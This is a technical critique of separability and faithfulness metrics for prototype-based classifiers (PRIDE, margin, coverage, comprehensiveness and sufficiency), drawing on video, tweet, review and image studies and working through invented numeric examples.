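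$$s_j=\cos\left(P_i(x),\,P_j^{\text{real}}\right),\qquad j=1,\dots,N$$

PRIDE is the similarity to the prototype's own category minus the mean of the other $N-1$ similarities:

$$\text{PRIDE}_i(x)=s_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j$$

The published formula for the similarities has $P_i^{\text{real}}$ where it should have $P_j^{\text{real}}$. Taken literally, it would compare each prototype with its own reference $N$ times, so every PRIDE score would be zero. The surrounding text makes the intended calculation clear.

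The subtraction corrects for spaces in which all the cosines are high. A prototype with a similarity of 0.90 to its own reference and 0.85 to each of the others has a PRIDE of only 0.05. One with similarities of 0.50 and 0.10 has a PRIDE of 0.40, and its category is much easier to identify. If a shared direction adds the same amount to every cosine, PRIDE doesn't change.

Ni and colleagues changed the reference prototype from an average of image embeddings, which Zhang and colleagues use, to an average of the prototypes produced by the method being judged. With a fixed encoder, Zhang and colleagues' reference is the same for every method. With Ni and colleagues' version, if a method moved all its prototypes for clapping towards waving, the reference for clapping would move with them, and their similarity to it could remain high.

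The average that a prototype is compared with also includes the prototype itself. If two prototypes are at right angles, each has a cosine of 0.71 with their average, although their cosine with each other is 0. With 100 such prototypes the cosine with the average is 0.10, and the distortion is smaller when the prototypes resemble one another. The video categories contain enough clips that this matters little, but in a small category it would be safer to leave the prototype out of its own average.

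### PRIDE and accuracy side by side

Ni and colleagues computed PRIDE on four collections of video clips. The most difficult is Something-Something V2 (SSv2), whose actions often differ only in details. They report PRIDE and accuracy in separate tables and don't compare the two across collections, so the table below combines their figures. All the versions use CLIP's image encoder, so the "with labels" columns show the effect of adding MORN's text prototypes.

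| Collection | Classifier | PRIDE without labels | PRIDE with labels | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | STRM | 10.0 | 17.1 | 79.3% | 84.4% |
| HMDB51 | TRX | 7.4 | 17.4 | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| UCF101 | STRM | 17.5 | 23.5 | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| UCF101 | TRX | 15.3 | 24.4 | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Kinetics | STRM | 16.5 | 26.5 | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Kinetics | TRX | 16.4 | 26.9 | 86.7% | 91.6% |
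| SSv2 | STRM | 8.6 | 48.2 | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| SSv2 | TRX | 10.4 | 47.3 | 64.4% | 71.1% |

The PRIDE values are evidently multiplied by 100, so a score of 48.2 means that the prototype's cosine similarity to its own reference is 0.482 higher than its average cosine similarity to the other references. Ni and colleagues describe increases in the score as percentages, but they are differences between scores rather than proportions.

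Within a single collection, PRIDE follows accuracy fairly well. Adding labels raised PRIDE in all eight comparisons and accuracy in seven. The exception is STRM on UCF101, where PRIDE rose from 17.5 to 23.5 while accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.6%. STRM had little room to improve there, although TRX's accuracy on the same collection rose from 95.9% to 96.9%. Between STRM and TRX, the classifier with the higher PRIDE was also the more accurate in six of eight cases, and in one of the other two the PRIDE values were almost equal.

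When the prototypes don't include labels, ranking the four collections by STRM's PRIDE gives the same order as ranking them by its accuracy. When labels are included, higher PRIDE no longer goes with higher accuracy across collections. SSv2 has by far the highest PRIDE and the lowest accuracy. STRM's PRIDE is about twice as high on SSv2 as on UCF101, but it makes nearly five times as many mistakes on SSv2. The labels therefore seem to have changed what PRIDE measures, and by different amounts in different collections.

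Ni and colleagues attribute the large rise on SSv2 to its labels being more complicated and informative. They also suggest that a more elaborate way of adding the labels made STRM less accurate on SSv2 because some labels are too similar to be useful, such as pouring something "into" something and "onto" something. Both statements may be true, since a long label can be informative and still closely resemble another, but similar labels make it harder to explain why the prototypes are so well separated.

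A PRIDE of 0.48 on one dataset is therefore not evidence of better prototypes than a PRIDE of 0.24 on another. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same data, encoder and categories, with reference prototypes made in the same way. Even then, a difference in scores may have more than one cause.

### A good score for a prototype in the wrong place

Ni and colleagues write that PRIDE can "accurately reflect the category separability of prototypes". An invented example shows why this is too strong. Suppose there are nine actions, and the prototype for clapping has a similarity of 0.70 to its own reference, 0.75 to the reference for waving and 0.20 to each of the other seven. Its average similarity to the other categories is

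$$\frac{0.75+7\times0.20}{8}\approx0.27$$

so its PRIDE is 0.70 − 0.27 = 0.43. That looks good, but the prototype is closer to waving than to clapping. The seven unrelated actions bring the average down and hide the one that matters.

Without those seven actions, PRIDE would be 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05. With fifteen such actions instead of seven, it would be about 0.47. Adding easy categories to a dataset therefore raises the score even when the prototype stays the same. HMDB51 has 10 test categories and SSv2 has 24, which is another reason not to compare PRIDE across the video collections.

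A better measure for finding such errors is the margin, the similarity to the prototype's own reference minus the highest similarity to any other:

$$\text{margin}_i(x)=s_i-\max_{j\ne i}s_j$$

For the clapping prototype, the margin is −0.05. A negative margin means that the prototype is closer to another category than to its own, whereas a positive PRIDE score does not show whether this is the case. The sign of the margin gives the same information as ranking the rows of a lexicon matrix, and its size shows how much the prototype's closeness to its own category differs from its closeness to the nearest other category.

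The margin also has a weakness, because it depends on a single rival category. If two categories are almost the same, as pouring "into" and pouring "onto" may be, even well-made prototypes will have small margins, so it helps to name the rival along with the margin. A margin of 0.02 between two kinds of pouring may be acceptable, but the same margin between pouring and clapping would suggest a fault. PRIDE is still useful alongside the margin because it measures how far a prototype stands out from the categories in general.

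Averaging PRIDE scores can hide a bad prototype, just as averaging prototypes can in the lexicon check. Ni and colleagues partly address this for HMDB51 by plotting each category separately, and PRIDE and accuracy rose in every one. But a category's PRIDE can rise while its prototype remains closest to the wrong reference. Reporting how many prototypes have a negative margin would reveal this, using only the similarities already computed for PRIDE.

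### Adding a label can raise PRIDE by itself

MORN's reference prototypes are averages of its own prototypes, so the references and the prototypes it scores both include the same kind of label vector. This can raise PRIDE even if the visual part does not change.

Suppose the visual part of a prototype has a cosine of 0.5 with the visual part of its own reference and 0.4 with that of one other category, so its PRIDE is 0.10. All these vectors have length 1. Now add a label vector of length 1 to each of them, one for the prototype and its own reference and a different one for the other category. If the label vectors are at right angles to each other and to all the visual vectors, every combined vector has length $\sqrt2$, and the new cosines are

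$$\frac{0.5+1}{\sqrt2\times\sqrt2}=0.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.4+0}{\sqrt2\times\sqrt2}=0.20$$

Adding the labels raises PRIDE from 0.10 to 0.55. Averaging the two parts instead of summing them, as MORN does, would give the same result because cosines don't depend on length. Even if the visual part were slightly closer to the wrong category, with a cosine of 0.5 to that category and 0.4 to the right one, PRIDE would be 0.45 after adding the labels. The margin would have the same problem, since it equals PRIDE when there is only one other category.

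Such an addition may not improve any classification. If a new clip is also at right angles to the label vectors, these vectors reduce its cosine with every prototype by the same factor, so the closest prototype stays the same and accuracy doesn't change.

This result depends on the references also containing the labels. If they contained only visual information, like those of Zhang and colleagues, the cosines in the example would fall from 0.5 and 0.4 to about 0.35 and 0.28, and PRIDE would drop from 0.10 to 0.07. The same change to the prototypes can therefore raise PRIDE a lot or lower it slightly, depending on whether the references include the labels.

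CLIP places a clip of someone clapping near the word "clapping", so real label vectors are not at right angles to the clips, and a label can move a prototype towards the clips it should match. This seems to have happened, since accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 10.7 percentage points, which an arithmetic effect alone would not have caused. MORN probably did improve the prototypes, but its PRIDE values exaggerate how much, because part of the rise in PRIDE would have occurred even if the prototypes had not improved.

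The SSv2 result may be a case of this. Under the assumptions of the example, but with a cosine of $c$ between the labels of different categories, the new PRIDE is

$$\frac{\text{old PRIDE}+1-c}{2}$$

For STRM, the published figures would fit label vectors with an average cosine of about 0.76 on HMDB51, 0.70 on UCF101, 0.64 on Kinetics and 0.12 on SSv2. The trainable text network may therefore have spread the SSv2 labels much further apart than the others. It also had more training in which to do so, with 75,000 episodes on SSv2 and 10,000 on each of the other collections. These cosines are rough estimates, because the visual parts also changed in training and the vectors may differ in length. Computing PRIDE separately for $P^V$ and $P^T$ would show how much each contributed.

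Ni and colleagues also tested versions of STRM and TRX with an ordinary image encoder and BERT as the text encoder. Unlike CLIP's two encoders, these had not been trained to match pictures with text. Both versions were less accurate than the originals on all four collections. STRM's accuracy on SSv2, for example, fell from 68.1% to 59.3%. The published PRIDE values cover only the versions with CLIP, but calculating PRIDE for the BERT versions would be a good test of the score. If PRIDE also rose when the BERT labels made the classifiers worse, it would be clear that adding labels raises the score whether or not they help.

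### Training a classifier to score well

Ni and colleagues went on to use PRIDE in training. They added a PRIDE loss to the usual cross-entropy loss, with a learned weight to balance the two. The PRIDE loss is

$$L_{\text{PRIDE}}=-\log\frac{\exp\left(P_i(x)\cdot P_i^{\text{real}}/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(P_i(x)\cdot P_j^{\text{real}}/\tau\right)}$$

This is an example of InfoNCE, a common loss for pulling matching items together and pushing others apart. It falls when a prototype becomes more similar to its own reference or less similar to the other references. $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how much the loss concentrates on the most similar wrong categories.

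The sum, as printed, runs over the novel categories, which were set aside for testing. Using their reference prototypes in training would have compromised the test. Ni and colleagues more likely used the training categories and carried the symbol over from the definition of PRIDE.

PRIDE gives all the other categories equal weight, whereas the PRIDE loss gives more weight to the most similar ones. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that this kind of loss penalises the most similar wrong items more as the temperature falls, and approaches a simple loss with equal weights only as the temperature becomes very high. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives the low-temperature limit, in which only the most similar wrong item counts. For vectors of length 1, the PRIDE loss therefore resembles PRIDE at a high temperature and the margin at a low one.

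For the clapping prototype at a temperature of 0.1, waving receives about 97% of the total penalty on wrong categories, compared with 12.5% if all eight counted equally. The fraction inside the logarithm, which works like the probability of the correct category, is about 0.37. A second prototype with the same similarity of 0.70 to its own reference and about 0.27 to each of the eight others would also have a PRIDE of 0.43, but its fraction would be about 0.90. The loss can therefore reflect an error that doesn't show up in the PRIDE score.

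Training with the PRIDE loss improved accuracy slightly:

| Collection | STRM with labels | With PRIDE loss added | TRX with labels | With PRIDE loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 84.4% | 85.5% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| UCF101 | 94.6% | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Kinetics | 90.5% | 91.2% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| SSv2 | 73.6% | 73.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% |

The average gain is about 0.8 percentage points for STRM and 0.5 for TRX. Some of the eight differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them, but none is negative. The gains support the idea that separating the categories helps a classifier. Ni and colleagues also take them as confirmation that PRIDE is a sound measure, but the loss that produced them weights the categories differently from the PRIDE score.

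A high PRIDE score is also weaker evidence of good prototypes once a classifier has trained on the PRIDE loss, because training can lower the loss without changing the useful part of a prototype. In the example with cosines of 0.5 and 0.4, the text network could make the label vectors three times as long. The cosines would then be 0.95 and 0.04, and PRIDE would be 0.91, but the visual part would be as ambiguous as before. Computing the score on new clips would not solve this, because their prototypes would contain the same long label vectors.

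Ni and colleagues sensibly judge the versions trained with the PRIDE loss by their accuracy. Testing whether the prototypes also improved would require a measure that the loss doesn't directly optimize. The margin would be a poor choice because training with a low temperature optimizes it almost directly. It would be more informative to compare only the visual parts of the prototypes with the average embeddings of unused clips, because longer label vectors could not affect the result.

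## What PRIDE shows when it is used on text

PRIDE requires a reference prototype for every category. Ni and colleagues could average over all the clips of an action because every clip had a label. In ProtoDep's data only the users have labels, so nobody can pick out the tweets about fatigue and average their embeddings. Mahdavinejad and colleagues therefore use a single tweet as the reference for each symptom, the one closest to that symptom's entries in the lexicon of Yazdavar and colleagues.

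### From the lexicon to a tweet to a score

The encoder first embeds the lexicon entries for symptom $j$, which gives the list a position $\ell_j$. A program then searches the dataset for the nearest tweet $t_j$, and PRIDE compares the symptom's prototype $p^j$ with all nine of these tweets:

$$t_j=\arg\max_t\ \cos\left(f(t),\ell_j\right)$$

$$\text{PRIDE}_j=\cos\left(p^j,f(t_j)\right)-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\left(p^j,f(t_i)\right)$$

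Here $f$ is the encoder. Mahdavinejad and colleagues don't specify whether $p^j$ is the average of a symptom's seven prototypes, as in the lexicon comparison, or whether they score each prototype separately.

The paper presents PRIDE as a second method of evaluating the prototypes, but it depends on the same lexicon and encoder as the first. If each tweet's embedding matched that of its lexicon list, PRIDE would add no information, because one could calculate it from the lexicon matrix by subtracting the mean of the rest of the row from the diagonal value. For the fatigue prototype in the invented three-symptom matrix, PRIDE would be 0.58 − (0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.055, which is positive even though the prototype is closer to the sleep terms than to the fatigue terms.

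Real tweets will not coincide with the lists, and how much they add depends on how far away they are. If a prototype has a cosine of $a$ with a list and the tweet has a cosine of $c$ with the same list, the cosine between the prototype and the tweet must lie in the range

$$ac\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.70. If the tweet is very close to the fatigue terms, with $c$ = 0.95, the range is 0.44 to 0.89, so a good result in the lexicon check nearly guarantees a fairly high similarity to the tweet. If $c$ is 0.60, the range is −0.15 to 0.99, so the lexicon result barely limits the similarity, but a tweet that far from the fatigue terms may not be about fatigue. The second check therefore becomes less independent of the first as the tweet becomes more suitable by the lexicon's standard.

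The problem would be worse in the version of ProtoDep whose prototypes start from the tweets nearest the lexicon, because PRIDE uses those same tweets as references. The averaged prototypes would nearly match their references before training, so a high score after training could simply mean that they had hardly moved. The published scores appear to come from versions that start from GPT-4's sentences.

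### What one unsuitable tweet can do

A tweet can contain several of the lexicon's fatigue terms without describing a symptom, as in this invented example:

| Reference tweet for fatigue | Similarity to the fatigue prototype | Prototype's average similarity to the other eight references | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No energy for anything this week" | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| "Tired, drained, exhausted: my phone by noon" | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

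The fatigue prototype is the same in both rows, but its score with the second tweet makes it look as if training had ruined it. The other symptoms' scores also change slightly. For example, if the sleep prototype has a similarity of 0.50 to the first tweet and 0.30 to the second, its PRIDE rises by 0.20/8 = 0.025 when the second tweet replaces the first as the fatigue reference. Mahdavinejad and colleagues don't list the nine tweets they used, so readers can't judge whether the tweets were suitable.

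Averaging the embeddings of several expert-labelled tweets would make the reference more reliable. Suppose every fatigue tweet has an embedding of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the direction that fatigue tweets share, while the rest of each embedding reflects unrelated details. The average of five such tweets has a cosine of about 0.86 with the shared direction, and the average of twenty has about 0.96. If one of the twenty were about a phone and had nothing in common with the others, the cosine would still be about 0.95.

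Experts reading the phone tweet would also probably reject it, which a search by cosine similarity cannot do. Their labels would make the reference independent of the lexicon, though not of the encoder. This approach was feasible, since the undergraduates who worked with Yazdavar and colleagues had already labelled thousands of tweets by symptom. References made from those tweets would have been much closer to what Ni and colleagues intended. However, the scores would not be comparable with the published ones, because averaging raises cosines.

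### Nine positive scores

ProtoDep has a positive PRIDE score for all nine symptoms. Mahdavinejad and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact values, and conclude that the prototypes are distinct and representative.

A prototype unrelated to its label would have a roughly 50% probability of a positive score. If the nine scores were independent, all of them would be positive by chance about once in 512 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But, as with the shuffled-lexicon test, the result could have been just as good before training.

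As with the clapping prototype, a positive score also doesn't mean that a prototype is closest to its own reference. In ProtoDep, the other references most likely to be closer are those for the two mood symptoms, which resembled the others in the lexicon comparison. Suppose the fatigue prototype has a similarity of 0.50 to its own tweet, 0.52 to each of the two mood tweets and 0.25 to each of the remaining six. Its PRIDE is about 0.18, even though both mood tweets are closer to it than its own. The score would then not reveal the one irregularity that the researchers had noticed in the lexicon matrix. Either the full 9 × 9 matrix of similarities between prototypes and reference tweets or the margin for each symptom would show whether this happened.

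### Depressed and non-depressed users

The user prototypes are a fairer test because every user has a label. Mahdavinejad and colleagues average the user vectors in each class to get two reference prototypes, much as Ni and colleagues did with video. The PRIDE scores are 0.27 for the depressed class and 0.33 for the non-depressed class.

PRIDE averages over the wrong classes, which can hide one that is close to the prototype. With only two classes, there is just one wrong class, so PRIDE equals the margin, and a positive score means that a user prototype is closer to its own class than to the other.

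Each class has three prototypes, but the researchers give only one score per class. If that score is an average, one of the three could still be misplaced.

Positive scores are also to be expected from the way ProtoDep learns. The losses pull each user prototype towards users with its label, while the rest of the network learns to produce user vectors that separate the two classes. A classifier with an F1 of 0.94 is unlikely to have prototypes on the wrong sides. The scores confirm that the two groups are separate in ProtoDep's space, but not that depression separates them. If ProtoDep told the groups apart by the dates of the news they tweeted about, the average depressed user and the depressed prototypes would share that feature, and PRIDE would be just as high. A more demanding test would compute the references from users in another collection, with matching dates for both groups.

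### Does accuracy come at the expense of meaning?

Mahdavinejad and colleagues also interpret their results as showing a trade-off between performance and interpretability. ProtoDep-Acc was their most accurate version, but they took its PRIDE scores as a sign that it had failed to learn meaningful symptom prototypes. A version trained with the Sinkhorn loss alone had better PRIDE scores but the lowest F1 of the three.

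There could be a real conflict between F1 and PRIDE. The labels come from what users disclosed about themselves, and nine questionnaire symptoms may not be the best predictors of those disclosures. Prototypes that are free to follow news stories or writing style could classify users better while losing their original meanings. If so, gradually increasing the weight of a single loss should raise F1 while lowering PRIDE. Three versions with different combinations of losses can't establish that pattern.

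Results from other text classifiers suggest that any such conflict is not universal. *ProtoSiTex* reports an accuracy of 96.57% on film reviews for a prototype classifier, compared with 96.34% for RoBERTa-Large, the encoder it is built on. On tweets sorted by emotion, the figures are 84.17% and 83.18%. Prototypes did not make these classifiers less accurate, but the comparison doesn't measure how meaningful the prototypes were.

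The losses in ProtoDep-Acc may have caused the low scores instead. The Sinkhorn loss gives every prototype a share of the tweets for its symptom, which keeps all seven near real tweets. A triplet loss depends on relative distances, so it can fall when a prototype moves away from the wrong examples without moving closer to the right ones. For example, a prototype might have a similarity of 0.60 to its own reference and an average of 0.30 to the others. If it then gains a component three times its original length, at right angles to all nine reference tweets, every cosine shrinks by a factor of √10. PRIDE falls from 0.30 to about 0.09, but the symptoms keep the same order of similarity. The prototype is now far from every reference tweet, but it isn't confused with another symptom. The chart of PRIDE scores alone can't distinguish this kind of distance from confusion between symptoms.

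Changing the losses may also have raised accuracy through the user prototypes while damaging the symptom prototypes. ProtoDep uses the same kinds of loss for symptoms and users, and ProtoDep-Acc may well do so too. A triplet loss can use true labels to separate depressed users from the rest, but for symptoms it has only ProtoDep's own guesses about which symptom each tweet belongs to. One could test this explanation by training a version with the triplet loss for users and the Sinkhorn loss for symptoms. If that version had both a high F1 and high PRIDE scores, it would not be necessary to choose between accuracy and meaningful prototypes.

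A third explanation is that ProtoDep-Acc hardly uses its symptom prototypes. If the similarities to the six user prototypes are enough to classify users, the symptom prototypes can drift without making the classifier less accurate. Mahdavinejad and colleagues publish the final layer's weights only for the symptoms, so readers can't compare them with the weights for the user prototypes. Retraining ProtoDep-Acc with the symptom scores removed from both the final layer and the tweet embeddings would settle this. If F1 stayed the same, the symptoms would be unnecessary, but a large fall would mean that the symptom prototypes contributed to accuracy despite their poor scores, as a real trade-off requires.

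The second and third explanations are compatible, and together they seem more likely than a real conflict. The starting point of the symptom prototypes made almost no difference to ProtoDep-Acc's accuracy, as we would expect if those prototypes mattered little. But the evidence is weak, and none of the three explanations would make ProtoDep-Acc's symptom explanations trustworthy.

### Distances between labels

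Some measures of separation don't need a reference tweet. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such a measure while trying to work out what an undocumented classifier's labels mean. A language model writes sentences around dictionary words, and a program keeps the ones the classifier gives a certain label, then selects a representative set for each label. These prototypes are readable sentences, not learned vectors like ProtoDep's.

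For each of $K$ labels $y$, Du and colleagues average the embeddings $z$ of the selected sentences to get a centre $c_y$. They compute the average distance from a sentence to its own centre and the average distance between pairs of centres:

$$d_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_y\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{z\in y}\left(1-\cos(z,c_y)\right)$$

$$d_{\text{between}}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{y<y'}\left(1-\cos(c_y,c_{y'})\right)$$

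Here $n_y$ is the number of sentences for label $y$. The ratio $r=d_{\text{between}}/d_{\text{within}}$ is high when the labels are compact and far apart. The table gives the ratio for five classifiers, measured with two encoders, along with words a language model proposed to describe one of the labels. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a language model's safety rules.

| Classifier | Number of labels | Ratio with Sentence-BERT | Ratio with SimCSE | True label and proposed description |
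|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2 | 1.92 | 1.78 | Spam: irrationality, trustlessness |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 1.67 | 1.58 | Jailbreak: fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | 2 | 1.24 | 1.27 | Toxic: irrationality, harm |
| Emotion | 7 | 1.18 | 1.25 | Joy: joy, cheerfulness |
| Sentiment | 5 | 1.07 | 1.12 | Very positive: successful, happiness |

Du and colleagues suggest that a ratio above 1 indicates meaningful structure. That threshold is too low. Suppose each label has $n$ sentences that are completely unrelated, with all their embeddings at right angles. Each sentence then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with its own centre, and the centres are at right angles to one another, so the ratio is

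$$r=\frac{1}{1-1/\sqrt n}$$

This ratio is above 1 whenever there is more than one sentence per label. With 70 sentences per label it is about 1.14, which is higher than either ratio for the sentiment classifier. The sentiment sentences may have had little in common. Their average distance from their own centre was 0.88 with Sentence-BERT, so their average cosine with that centre was 0.12. For embeddings of length 1, this implies that two sentences with the same label typically had a cosine of roughly 0.01 or less. A sensible baseline would be the ratio after shuffling the sentences among the labels.

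The table also shows that well-separated labels are not necessarily easy to name. The emotion classifier's descriptions match the true labels almost one for one, even though its ratio is one of the lowest. A reader would be unlikely to guess "jailbreak" from the descriptions "fulfillment" and "prerequisites", although the ratio there is much higher.

Du and colleagues select sentences using a score that includes the term $1-\max_{y'\ne y}\cos(z,c_{y'})$, which, like the margin, penalises similarity to the nearest other label. The final ratio, however, averages over all pairs of labels. Seven emotions make 21 pairs, so two nearly identical emotions could go unnoticed. Selecting sentences for separation also tends to raise the ratio, although measuring it with different encoders reduces this effect.

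If applied to ProtoDep, the ratio would show whether the nine groups of prototypes were distinct, but not whether their names were correct, because swapping the labels "sleep" and "fatigue" leaves every distance unchanged. The swap would change PRIDE's results, which is an advantage of comparing prototypes with labelled references, even imperfect ones.

### Coverage and contrast in ProtoSiTex

Prototypes can be far apart because they have moved into regions with no real text. ProtoSiTex, which assigns one or more labels to each review, therefore combines a loss that spreads its $q$ prototypes apart with one for coverage, which keeps each of them near at least one phrase. Written as measures, they are

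$$\text{coverage gap}=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(1-\max_i\cos(e_i,p_j)\right)$$

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{q(q-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(p_i,p_j)^2$$

The indices in the published version of the coverage loss are inconsistent, so the first formula follows the loss's stated aim. Both values should be low. A coverage gap of 0 means that every prototype points in the same direction as some phrase, and an overlap of 0 means that all prototypes are at right angles to one another.

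The overlap can be misleadingly low when there are many prototypes. If two of twenty prototypes are near duplicates with a cosine of 0.9, and all the other pairs are at right angles, the overlap is only 0.004. Also reporting the cosine of the most similar pair would reveal the duplicates.

This training also did not stop ProtoSiTex from missing labels when categories share evidence. One hotel review praises a spacious room with a balcony and a view of the valley. Its correct labels are "Room & Amenities" and "Location & Surrounding", but ProtoSiTex predicted only the first. The researchers attribute such errors to related prototypes capturing overlapping evidence.

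Some overlap between symptoms is appropriate, especially in depression. People who sleep badly are often tired and mention both in one tweet, so an accurate fatigue prototype may be fairly close to the sleep reference. PRIDE penalizes that closeness. Pushing the prototypes further apart would improve the score but could make the fatigue prototype less like the way people describe fatigue.

The hotel data would be good for testing PRIDE with proper references. In 3,002 reviews, annotators marked the phrases that justified each of eight labels, such as food or location. Averaging the embeddings of each label's phrases would give a reference that doesn't require a lexicon or a single representative text.

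### Separation in image classifiers

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied 22 measures of interpretability to three kinds of image classifier. The measures include the average cosine distance, $1-\cos(p_i,p_j)$, between prototypes of the same class and between prototypes of different classes. Schlinge and colleagues want both distances to be large. They want prototypes of the same class to be far apart because the prototypes for a bird species, for example, should represent different parts, such as the beak and the wing. Du and colleagues, who work with text, want sentences with the same label to be close together.

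ProtoDep falls between these cases. Ideally, some of its sleep prototypes would represent insomnia and others oversleeping, so they should not all be the same but should still be closer to one another than to the fatigue prototypes. A single average distance can't show whether both conditions hold.

Schlinge and colleagues also measure how selectively each prototype responds. They divide its similarities to all the test images, relative to the highest one, into ten bins and compute the entropy

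$$H=-\sum_{u=1}^{10}h_u\log h_u$$

where $h_u$ is the share of images in bin $u$. They treat low entropy as a sign that a prototype responds mainly to the intended classes. But a prototype that is equally similar to every image puts them all in one bin, which gives an entropy of 0, the best possible score. The measure therefore needs to be read together with the similarities themselves.

In these experiments, higher accuracy went with greater separation. PIPNet, which learns by matching altered views of the same image, was the most accurate classifier on all four datasets, and the researchers judged it the most interpretable. It has no separate prototype vectors to compare, but the image features behind its decisions were the farthest apart. The prototypes in the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues and in a third model, ProtoPool, were generally closer together. This pattern is the opposite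 of the one in ProtoDep, but it doesn't prove that separation improves accuracy, because the three designs differ in many respects.

PIPNet's prototypes were still hard to interpret. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype represented from one picture, but the closest training image then suggested something else.

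## Testing whether a prototype affects the decision

A sleep prototype could match the sleep lexicon, lie next to tweets about insomnia and have a high PRIDE score without changing any classification. Those checks depend on the prototype's position in the embedding space, but its effect on the decision depends on how the rest of the network uses the similarities. Its class weight may be close to zero, or its similarity may be nearly the same for every user, so that it adds about the same amount to every score. Another prototype may supply the same information, or the classifier may rely on something other than the prototypes, as ProtoDep can with its user vector.

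To test whether a prototype affects the decision, researchers can remove the prototype, delete the words that supposedly match it, or delete all the other words. They then check whether the prediction changes.

### Removing one prototype

In a classifier that adds up weighted similarities, removing a prototype means setting its class weights to zero. In the noodle example, "good food" added 1.8 to the positive score and "slow service" added 1.6 to the negative score, which made the probability of "positive" about 55%. Without "good food", the positive score is 0 and the probability becomes

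$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{1.6}}\approx0.17$$

so the classifier now labels the review negative. If "slow service" is the one to go, the probability of "positive" rises to about 86%. Both prototypes clearly affect this decision.

Removing a single prototype can make it look less important than it is if similar ones remain. Suppose the classifier had ten identical copies of "good food", each with a weight of 0.3, instead of one with a weight of 3.0. Its predictions would be the same. Removing one copy would lower the positive score from 1.8 to 1.62, and the review would narrowly stay positive. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that none mattered, although removing all ten would reverse the decision. Removing similar prototypes together as well as separately helps avoid this mistake.

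A test can also overstate a prototype's effect. The invented "rude staff" prototype adds nearly the same amount to every review's negative score, so setting its weight to zero could turn many borderline reviews positive. A fairer test keeps the weight and replaces each review's similarity to the prototype with the average over all reviews, say 0.325. No score then changes by more than 0.05.

Removing a prototype without retraining shows whether this particular classifier used it. Retraining after the removal lets the other parts of the classifier compensate, so the test then shows only whether the task requires the prototype. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the class weights after replacing a prototype, so the steady accuracy they found doesn't mean that the original had no influence.

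### Removing the closest prototypes in proto-lm

Xie and colleagues used removals in 2023 to test whether proto-lm's explanations were faithful. They adapted two measures that DeYoung and colleagues had designed for explanations made of words. Comprehensiveness is the relative fall in the predicted class's score when a set $S$ of prototypes is missing, and sufficiency is the relative fall when only that set remains:

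$$\text{Comp}=\frac{z-z_{\text{without }S}}{z},\qquad \text{Suff}=\frac{z-z_{\text{only }S}}{z}$$

Here $z$ is the score with all the prototypes. If the set is what drives the decision, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

For each text, Xie and colleagues ranked the prototypes by similarity and took the closest 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, then the same percentages from the bottom of the ranking. They averaged the results over two datasets of film-review sentences and two that involve comparing sentence pairs. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the closest prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes made relatively little difference. They take these trends as evidence of faithfulness.

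However, the two measures may not be separate evidence. The published definition uses the raw score, which in proto-lm is a sum over the prototypes. If the full score is 10 and the set contributes 4, removing the set leaves 6 and keeping only the set leaves 4. Comprehensiveness is then 40% and sufficiency 60%, and the two always add up to 100%. The total could differ from 100% if the researchers used probabilities instead, as their phrase "model confidence" suggests.

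A fall in the raw score also doesn't necessarily affect the decision. By this definition, a prototype with equal weights for both classes could have high comprehensiveness even though it doesn't favor either class.

The trends show that the closest prototypes contribute more than the most distant ones. This is a weak test, because training pulls texts towards prototypes of their own class, and each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. A harder test would compare removing the closest prototypes with removing others picked at random from the same class. If both removals had the same effect, citing the closest few would be rather arbitrary. In a classifier with 1,000 prototypes, one of the sizes Xie and colleagues tried, even the smallest removal takes out ten, so the trends reveal little about any single prototype.

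### Deleting the words that match

Also in 2023, Fanconi and colleagues tested words instead of prototypes. Their program deletes the word in a review whose removal most reduces the review's similarity to a set of prototypes, and repeats this up to ten times. It then displays the smallest group of deleted words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop in similarity. For the test, they used the three prototypes that contributed most to each prediction.

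Comprehensiveness here is how many percentage points the predicted class's probability falls when the displayed words are removed. Sufficiency is how many points it falls when only those words remain. Suppose a classifier assigns a 95% probability that a review calling a film "insufferable" is negative. If that probability drops to 40% without the word and to 92% with only the word, comprehensiveness is 55 points and sufficiency is 3.

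The researchers compared their classifier with an older one by Lei and colleagues, which explains its predictions by selecting words from the text. Both classified film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

| Classifier | Comprehensiveness (points) | Sufficiency (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanconi and colleagues | 52.90 | 2.63 | 82.65% |
| Lei and colleagues | 19.12 | 5.81 | 73.84% |

The first figure is large enough that the deletions must have reversed some decisions, and probably many, because no probability can start above 100% and the average after deletion was therefore at most about 47%.

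The comparison with the older classifier is harder to interpret. Displaying more words tends to improve both measures, so a fair comparison requires both classifiers to display the same number of words. The prototype classifier also has an advantage because it chooses words by checking how deleting them affects similarity to the prototypes, and the test also deletes words. The test isn't fully circular, though, because it measures a fall in probability rather than in similarity. If the three prototypes had no influence on the prediction, there would be no particular reason to expect deleting the matching words to lower the probability.

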